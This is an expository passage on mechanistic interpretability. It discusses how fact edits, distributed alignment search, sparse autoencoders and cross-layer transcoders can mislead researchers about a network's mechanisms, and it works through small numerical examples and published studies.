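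In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues provide the best evidence that location can matter. They edited three models to give a different sport for certain athletes. To choose where to edit, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and selected the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs and compared the result with fine-tuning the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random.

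The researchers also asked about the athletes in multiple-choice form, which they had not used for the edit. Models edited at the selected MLPs gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited with any other choice of location. The researchers then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits to the selected MLPs, but up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. But when the task was to change the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf, most locations worked about equally well.

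This is much better evidence about location than a changed answer, because edits elsewhere did worse on the same tests. One other explanation remains, which is that the edit overrides the stored fact instead of changing it. An override would also carry over to multiple-choice questions if it acted before the model began using the fact in different ways. In the imaginary program, it would be a line that changes "Seattle" to "Paris" immediately after the table lookup, before any other part receives the answer.

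## Learned state swaps that can exceed what the network does

A state swap can change an answer in a way the network never would, just as an edit can override a fact without replacing it. Ordinary activation patching copies a component's whole state from one run into another. In newer methods, training selects a part of the state that, when copied, makes the output follow a proposed algorithm. The selected part may have this effect even though the network never uses it that way.

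### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

These methods are based on causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains the theory with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm first works out whether the objects match in the first pair (B₁) and in the second pair (B₂), then compares B₁ with B₂.

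In a network built by hand for this task, one unit holds x₁ − x₂ and another holds x₂ − x₁, with negative values changed to 0. Both units are 0 exactly when the first two objects are the same, so together they represent B₁. Two more units represent B₂ in the same way. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the algorithm and the network always produce the same output. For example, setting the network's units for B₁ to values that mean "no match" must produce the same output as setting B₁ to "no match" in the algorithm. The same must hold for every other change to B₁, B₂ or both.

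Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Suppose a network needs two numbers, x and y, but one unit holds x + y and another holds x − y. Neither unit stands for x, but a direction does, because raising both units by the same amount changes x and leaves y alone. A researcher can swap only the part of the state that lies along this direction. For a direction v of length 1,

new state = base state + (v · source state − v · base state) v

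If the base input has x = 1 and y = 2, its state is (3, −1). If the source has x = 5 and y = 0, its state is (5, 5). With v = (1, 1)/√2, the new state is (7, 3), so x is now 5 and y is still 2.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure, which in its usual form has five steps:

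1. The researcher proposes an algorithm, chooses a layer, and decides how many directions should stand for each variable.
2. She starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations, which gives them new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to each variable.
3. She runs the network on a base and a source input, replaces the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, rotates the state back, and lets the network finish.
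4. She works out what the algorithm would output after the same swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make that output more likely.
5. After many such pairs, she measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that she did not use for training.

The method can find structure that swapping whole units misses. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the two-pairs task, no sets of units matched the algorithm, but a rotation revealed the algorithm. However, step 4 rewards a direction only for producing the right output and doesn't check whether the network normally uses that direction.

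### A pathway that the network leaves dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network with three hidden units to show what can go wrong. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x). Their output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is x, carried entirely by the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is 0 for every input.

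Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so that a successful swap should make the network output 5.

| What the researcher swaps | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The two states differ along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 only because their first units differ. The swap spreads this difference equally over the first two units, raising each by 2. Raising the first unit doesn't change the output, but raising the second adds 4 to it. Swapping along this direction gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, even though the second unit plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

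#### The name task

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads in the name circuit and the name movers, which receive the position signal from the S-inhibition heads. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes very little. Its last step converts 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later.

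The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction in these activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped states between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. A cut of 100% in the table means the model no longer preferred the right name on average, and a negative cut means its preference grew.

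| What they swapped | Cut in the logit difference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, only the part that name movers can use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

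Copying the whole MLP state slightly helped the model, but copying one direction of the same state reduced its preference for the right name by almost half. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, as we would expect if the direction combined a disconnected part with a dormant one. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a similar test, and it closely resembled the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive.

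Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in most MLPs that lie between two parts of a model when one passes information to the other. The MLP's activations will usually vary with that information along one direction, and another direction can usually write the same information into the residual stream. A combination of the two directions will then seem to carry the information.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, where learned directions could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that, across a range of middle layers, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction, and that this intervention stops working when its disconnected part is removed. This would explain why edits succeed in layers that tracing does not identify.

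### Are these effects illusions?

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first object that real representations can fail the same test. In the three-unit network, the third unit really carries the signal, but even its direction has a part that cannot affect the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap using this shorter vector outputs 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would also count as an illusion by this test.

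The result depends on whether the researcher rescales the shorter vector to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but with the rescaled vector the swap outputs 5 again. The test still does not rule out the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in this network, because that direction leaves the same vector after rescaling and so also passes. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, where hundreds of dimensions can affect the output and different directions leave different vectors.

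Wu and colleagues also argue that the direction in the MLP had almost no effect, because it changed only 4.2% of answers. In their own work they routinely see much higher figures, such as about 85% in a larger model, and they would read 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. A percentage cut in the logit difference can also exaggerate an effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a swap lowers this to 50.25%, the cut is about 50%, although the answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but GPT-2's average lead for the right name on these sentences corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. Removing almost half of that lead is substantial, and Makelov and colleagues note that three such contributions together would change the answer.

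The objection is stronger for the experiments on facts, because the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The only algorithm the direction had to fit was "return the source's answer", so it could easily fail on any other pair.

Finally, Wu and colleagues say that a well-supported case would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". An MLP might contain two directions that both carry the position signal but whose effects cancel. Swapping the whole MLP would then have no effect, while swapping one direction would reveal half of a real mechanism. The three-unit network can also be described this way, as computing x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues admit they can't rule this out. But they found directions with even stronger effects after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Training cannot have put a cancelling mechanism into random weights, so this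 is good evidence that such directions arise whether or not the MLP has learned anything relevant to the task.

The two groups agree more than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They too conclude that the MLP holds hardly any information about position. Makelov and colleagues recommend running the search in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at that word must pass through it.

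#### States that no input produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common interventions, not only those that use learned directions, push a network's internal states outside their normal range. The paper calls this divergence harmless for some claims if it has no effect on later computation, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or dormant behaviour. It proposes an additional training objective that keeps swapped states closer to normal ones, but tests it only in simple settings. The objective reduces both kinds of divergence, and the paper offers no general way to tell them apart.

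The three-unit network shows why this is hard. Swapping the third unit gives the state (1, 0, 5), while the misleading swap gives (3, 2, 1). No input produces either state, because every input makes the first and third units equal, so a test that only checked whether a state was normal would reject both swaps. We can tell which one is misleading because we know from the weights that the second unit is always 0. In a real network, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

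### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation as its alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. The map could be any function that turns states into new coordinates and back again without losing information. Sutter and colleagues prove that with this much freedom, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

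1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always lead to different states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Each state still identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can act like a lookup table. It can recover the base and source inputs from their states and send each swap to a state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. In the earlier example of a network that sums three numbers, a researcher with an unrestricted map could make the same swap output 12 or 13, depending on which order of addition she wanted to find.

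Geiger and colleagues give a small example of a map that does part of the computation itself. In it, a circuit for the two-pairs task stores whether the first pair matches, and separately looks up the final answer from all four objects. The circuit never computes whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when the two stored values are equal, so a map that compares them will appear to find the missing variable. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that on a naive definition of computation, almost any physical system would count as running almost any program.

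#### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To see whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. For a small network trained on the two-pairs task, rotations had matched the algorithm well in early layers and much less well in the third. With the more flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer seemed to show where the network computes each variable. The most complex maps also scored above 80% on a network with random weights.

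They then tried the name task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable, the order of the names. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% before training began and throughout it.

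These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A network with random weights has no name-choosing mechanism, so the map must have learned to choose the names itself, using the random network as a source of information about the sentence. A perfect score from such a map is therefore almost no evidence about the mechanism of a trained model. But one algorithm for the two-pairs task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the flexible map was too small.

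### Three ways to restrict the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiments, rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as we would hope if the method measures the model. But Sutter and colleagues could not find a formal justification for preferring rotations on these grounds, and they note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. The restriction might also hide real mechanisms, because some small networks that repeat sequences of symbols store the symbols so that no rotation can separate them. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

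A second reply is to require that a map work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the name task was low. The perfect scores had therefore depended on names the map had already seen. This control is useful and easy to run, but it does not by itself favour rotations, since a more complicated map would also be acceptable if it worked on new inputs.

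Geiger and colleagues argue for both restrictions from how a system uses its representations. They adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent something, such as whether two faces have the same expression. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent it. For example, a network might enter its "same" state when given two faces with different expressions, and give the wrong answer as a result.

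Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted map can establish that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, because researchers can still use the map to control the output. But they deny that every such claim explains much. Suppose a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If she really compares each pair first, she should also solve it with arrows pointing up and down once she can tell them apart. An explanation based on states the network uses should support predictions of this kind, whereas a map that works like a lookup table gives no basis for predicting what happens with arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. They expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

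However, a learned swap can be simple and generalise to new examples while still relying on a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues used a rotation to find such a direction in GPT-2's MLP, and they tested it on names, objects and sentence templates not used in training. The condition that the system must use the information would exclude this direction, but applying it requires a way to measure what the network does without the learned direction.

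### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose such a measurement in *Whose Effect Is It?*. In their running example, the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B completes a film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", with "great" or "terrible". They compare this review with a negative version that has a different adjective and verb. The input's total effect, T, is the amount by which changing the whole input raises the logit of "terrible" relative to "great".

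Swapping the entire last state before the output has exactly the same effect as swapping the input, T, because the output depends on the input only through that state. But swapping a single direction of that state, learned with distributed alignment search, moved the answer by 3.0 T on average.

Swapping part of a state can change the output more than swapping the whole state if the rest of the difference has the opposite effect. Suppose the source and base states differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the whole state raises the output by 1. Swapping only the part along a learned direction 22.5° from the first axis changes the state by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by 1.207. The rest of the difference, (0.146, −0.354), would lower the output by 0.207. The two effects sum to 1, but the learned swap changes the second coordinate, which the change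 of input does not affect.

If the output depended only on the second coordinate, swapping the whole state would leave the output unchanged, while swapping along a 45° direction would raise it by 0.5. This is another example of the dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts always add up to the effect of the whole to a first approximation, which ignores the curvature of the network's response.

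The possible excess depends on the angle θ between the average change in the state and the direction to which the output responds. If all pairs of inputs share that direction, then approximately

largest effect of one direction ÷ effect of the whole state = ½ (1 + 1 ÷ cos θ)

The ratio is 1.5 at 60° and about 3.4 at 80°. For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, so most of the change in the last state was irrelevant to the choice between the answers, and a large excess was possible.

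#### The effect of the training objective

Distributed alignment search usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer. It therefore favours directions that move the output further than the source input would. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the objective. They trained two versions from the same initial directions, one with cross-entropy and the other with a squared error that was smallest when the effect equalled T.

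Across fourteen models, cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, with per-model medians between 1.64 and 3.00 T. Squared error ended a median of 3% from T. Both objectives were tested with the same networks, inputs and starting points, so this is very strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess at the last state. The network determines how large an excess is possible.

They found a similar pattern inside six smaller models. At 16,489 of 18,221 places, swapping the direction learned with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state there. At the verb in layer 10 of the film review, for example, swapping the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 T, and swapping the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T. Most of the learned direction's effect disappeared when they held the model's later attention patterns fixed, so that swap had worked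 mainly by changing how much later layers attended to each word.

Using T as the target for the squared error did not solve the problem inside the network, because most places normally produce only part of the total effect. Using the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place as the target brought the learned swap's effect close to that value. This confirms that the objective controls the size of the effect. It doesn't show that the network uses the learned direction, because a direction trained to have an effect of a given size will usually have it.

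The excess also affects comparisons between methods. CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, ranks methods for locating concepts by how strongly their swaps change the output. Distributed alignment search scores a median of two to three times as high as swapping the whole state, and the CausalGym paper treats its high scores as a sign that it finds the most causally effective features. Tanyel and Ayvaz reconstructed the comparison and found that the method led because its swaps had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at the same places, not because it found better places. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide this excess, because once a swap produces every desired answer, a stronger swap cannot raise the score.

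### Comparing the part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone reporting a learned effect. The researcher first measures the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, in case the network needs both. She then reports the learned effect as a multiple of the larger result, and attributes any excess to the direction that training chose. If the whole state has no measurable effect, she does not count the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place. In every case, she also repeats the learned swap with attention held fixed. For the film review, the comparison gives these results, in multiples of T:

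| Place | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | – |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

The effects of the whole states suggest that the adjective at layer 2 mattered more than the verb at layer 10, but the learned effects alone suggest the opposite.

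This check takes little compute and requires no training, but it measures only the size of an effect. In the name task, the direction in the residual stream cut the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. The direction therefore also shows an excess, although Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence that the name movers use something close to it. Researchers should not count the excess as further support for a direction, but it does not show that the direction is wrong.

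Swapping the whole state is also an imperfect reference when a place in the network contains two mechanisms that oppose each other. The swap measures their net effect, which may be close to zero even if the network uses both. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison does not settle whether such a case is an illusion or latent structure.

The comparison works best when the swap should produce the source input's own answer. Many tests of an algorithm deliberately use inputs that also differ in other ways. In the earlier example, the aim was to copy x = 5 and keep y = 2, but swapping the whole state would also have changed y to 0. That swap would give the wrong answer even if the learned direction was exactly right, so it could not serve as the reference.

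## Features and replacement models in large language models

To use distributed alignment search, a researcher must first propose a variable to look for. In a large language model, nobody can list all the variables in advance. Researchers can inspect individual MLP neurons instead, but these often respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers have therefore trained second models to rewrite the first model's activations in a more readable form. Any claim about the first model that is based on the second also depends on how closely the second resembles the first.

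### Sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for the confusing neurons is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, which works as long as only a few concepts are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard form. From an activation x, the autoencoder computes a much longer list of numbers, z, and uses it to rebuild x:

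z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The function f changes negative numbers to 0. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most of the numbers in z are 0 for any given input. Researchers call each number zⱼ, together with the direction W₂ assigns to it, a feature. To label a feature, they look at the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to do so.

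The loss has no term for the computation that the original model performs. Suppose an autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder can reconstruct this activation perfectly as 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the third feature, even if the model produced the activation by adding 3 units of one concept to 4 units of another.

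Early results were encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that descriptions predicted the activity of the autoencoders' learned features better than that of the baselines. But a good description of when a feature is active doesn't show that the language model learned or uses it.

### Random networks and random features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the untrained-network control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described a sample of features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored each description by how well a language model could use it to identify the words that activated the feature.

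The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest the random versions scored noticeably lower. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared. A high score may therefore require little more than representing each word with the same input vector every time. A random network preserves much of the information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" in it and a language model can describe the feature correctly.

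Trained and random networks did differ in their later layers, where features from trained models responded to a wider range of words, while features from random models mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual average score is not evidence that autoencoders find structure learned in training. They also cite an experiment on chess games in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

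Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 directions, and some directions appeared far more often than others. All four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. One recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, at least for data of this kind.

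They then tested restricted autoencoders on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, the directions could move only within a limited angle of where they started. In a third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stayed random.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions almost fixed | Directions fixed | Activation weights fixed |
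|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows use different types and settings of autoencoder, so values can be compared only within a row. Automated descriptions of the "almost fixed" features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained features. Guessing would score 0.5.

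Korznikov and colleagues emphasise the results for the "almost fixed" directions, but these are a weaker control than the name suggests. They could move by up to about 37°, so the autoencoders could still learn a good deal. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that has moved 37° towards a real feature can have a similarity of 0.6 to it. The completely fixed directions did clearly worse than the trained ones at reconstruction and editing, so success on those two measures is some evidence of learning. At detecting concepts, the completely fixed directions did exactly as well as the trained ones. Among more than 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

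#### Autoencoders of different sizes

If autoencoders recovered a model's true units, a larger autoencoder should find the same features as a smaller one, plus perhaps some rare ones. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so they carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. Leask also trained autoencoders on the feature directions of other autoencoders, and found that a large autoencoder's features often break down into combinations of a smaller one's, so they are not the smallest units.

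The problem also appears in practice. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, because each relevant feature covered only some of the contexts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists this splitting of features among the known failures of autoencoders, along with features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from different random values.

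### Steering and detection

Another common argument for features is that researchers can use them to control a model. In steering, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations, or raises the feature's value, and checks whether the output changes to match its label. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presented an interface for steering.

Simpler methods often steer language models better than sparse autoencoders do. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test of steering a Llama model to answer in a chosen language. One method took the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts and added it to the model's activations. It scored 84.5, while the same calculation with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods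 used different layers, so the gap may not come entirely from the autoencoder. Stanford's AxBench benchmark reports a similar result in its title, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

How much features appear to help with detection depends on the baseline. In some studies, classifiers trained on features beat classifiers trained on ordinary activations from the last word. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another study in which the apparent advantage of features shrank once the ordinary classifier could also combine information from all the words.

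Steering experiments can also mix the effect of an edit with the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is 10, the autoencoder reconstructs it as 9, and a researcher's edit raises the reconstructed value by 2. Putting 11 back into the model changes the activation by only 1, because the reconstruction error cancels half of the edit. To test the edit alone, the researcher should add 2 to the original 10.

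A clean steering result is weak evidence of mechanism. It shows only that a direction can change the output, just as editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't store. Poor steering is also weak evidence against a feature, since the model may use that feature as one of several influences on its answer. The comparisons with simple methods show that autoencoders often aren't the best tool for control, which weakens the argument that their usefulness proves them right.

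### Replacement models and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes the state at one place in a model but leaves open how the model gets from there to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's account of its method, use transcoders instead. A transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, using features that are rarely active. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer. Training minimises

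Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖w‖ a)

The first sum runs over layers, where y is an MLP's actual output and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction of it. The second sum runs over features, where a is a feature's activation, w contains all its output directions, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off, this penalty is closer to counting the active features than to adding up their strengths.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

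To study a single prompt, researchers build a *local* replacement model. It copies the original model's attention patterns on that prompt and adds an error term equal to the difference between each MLP's output and what the features give. If an MLP outputs 10 and the features give 8, the error term is 2. The local replacement model therefore matches the original's output exactly. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because it would occur however bad they were.

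The researchers draw an attribution graph from the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another, and the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input.

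A full graph can have millions of edges. Removing the least influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with related meanings and draw a simple diagram of the groups.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin in sentences like this.

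In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The "Texas" features and this group both lead to a "say Austin" group. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model first identifies Texas and then its capital, though a shortcut also contributes to the answer.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Claude give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers had chosen the labels and groups before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

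In the most specific test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they then inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

If the model didn't use the "Texas" features, this swap should have had no such effect, so it is good evidence that these features matter. It is weaker evidence that the model identifies the state as a separate step, because the "California" features came from a prompt whose answer was "Sacramento" and might carry that answer as well as the state. A researcher could check by inserting the same features into a prompt about the state's largest city. If the features represent California, the model should output "Los Angeles".

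The method also guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions. It holds activations at their chosen values up to a certain layer, so any effects on features before that layer must match the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answers.

#### A sum that fits less neatly

Anthropic's analysis of addition shows how easily a researcher can read too much into one successful intervention. On "36+59=", the graph has one path that adds the last digits, 6 and 9, and others that estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the 6, the model answered 98, and when they inhibited those for the 9, it answered 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, which fits the general claim that a separate path handles the last digit. The first result alone could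 also suggest that the model had added 9 to itself, since 9+9 ends in 8. But then inhibiting the 9 should have made it add 6 to itself and answer 92.

In this example, they could also check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which exposed many mistakes in the labels they had given the features based on ordinary text. No such complete check exists for most features in a language model.

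#### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by each node's influence, came from features and words rather than error terms. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt.

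The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows only that "Sally" in the text led to "Sally" in the answer, not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

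### Matching activations by a different computation

The main difficulty, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, is that even when a transcoder reproduces the model's activations accurately, "there is no guarantee that it does so via the same mechanisms." Training it on varied text and requiring it to match every layer, not just the final output, should make a different computation less likely, but doesn't rule one out.

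They therefore measured how well the graphs predict the effects of changing the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The graphs are fairly reliable for short steps but much less reliable for the long chains that many of the most interesting claims concern.

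#### A transcoder that memorises

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows how a transcoder can come to compute something different from the original network. The original network replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. It treats each position separately, with one unit for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random lists learns the same units.

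Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole output at once, although the original network does nothing special with it. The sparsity penalty favours memorising the list because that takes one active feature, while handling it position by position takes three.

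For example, suppose the memorising feature has the value x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, or 0 if that is negative, and adds this value to each of the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), its value is 1 and the output is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the original network outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph for this input would show the first number affecting the second output, which does not happen in the original network.

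Olah tried a possible remedy, adding a penalty for responding differently from the original network to small changes in the input. This removed the memorising feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and suspects that matching these responses perfectly would be the wrong goal for a real model, where superposition blurs them. The example still shows that an account of the computation can be false even when reconstruction is good and the features are readable.

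#### Steps that disappear

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model by skipping steps, because one feature can write to many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in successive layers. The cross-layer version merged these into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other in the ordinary transcoders. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, so it is wrong about the original model if the same interaction happens there.

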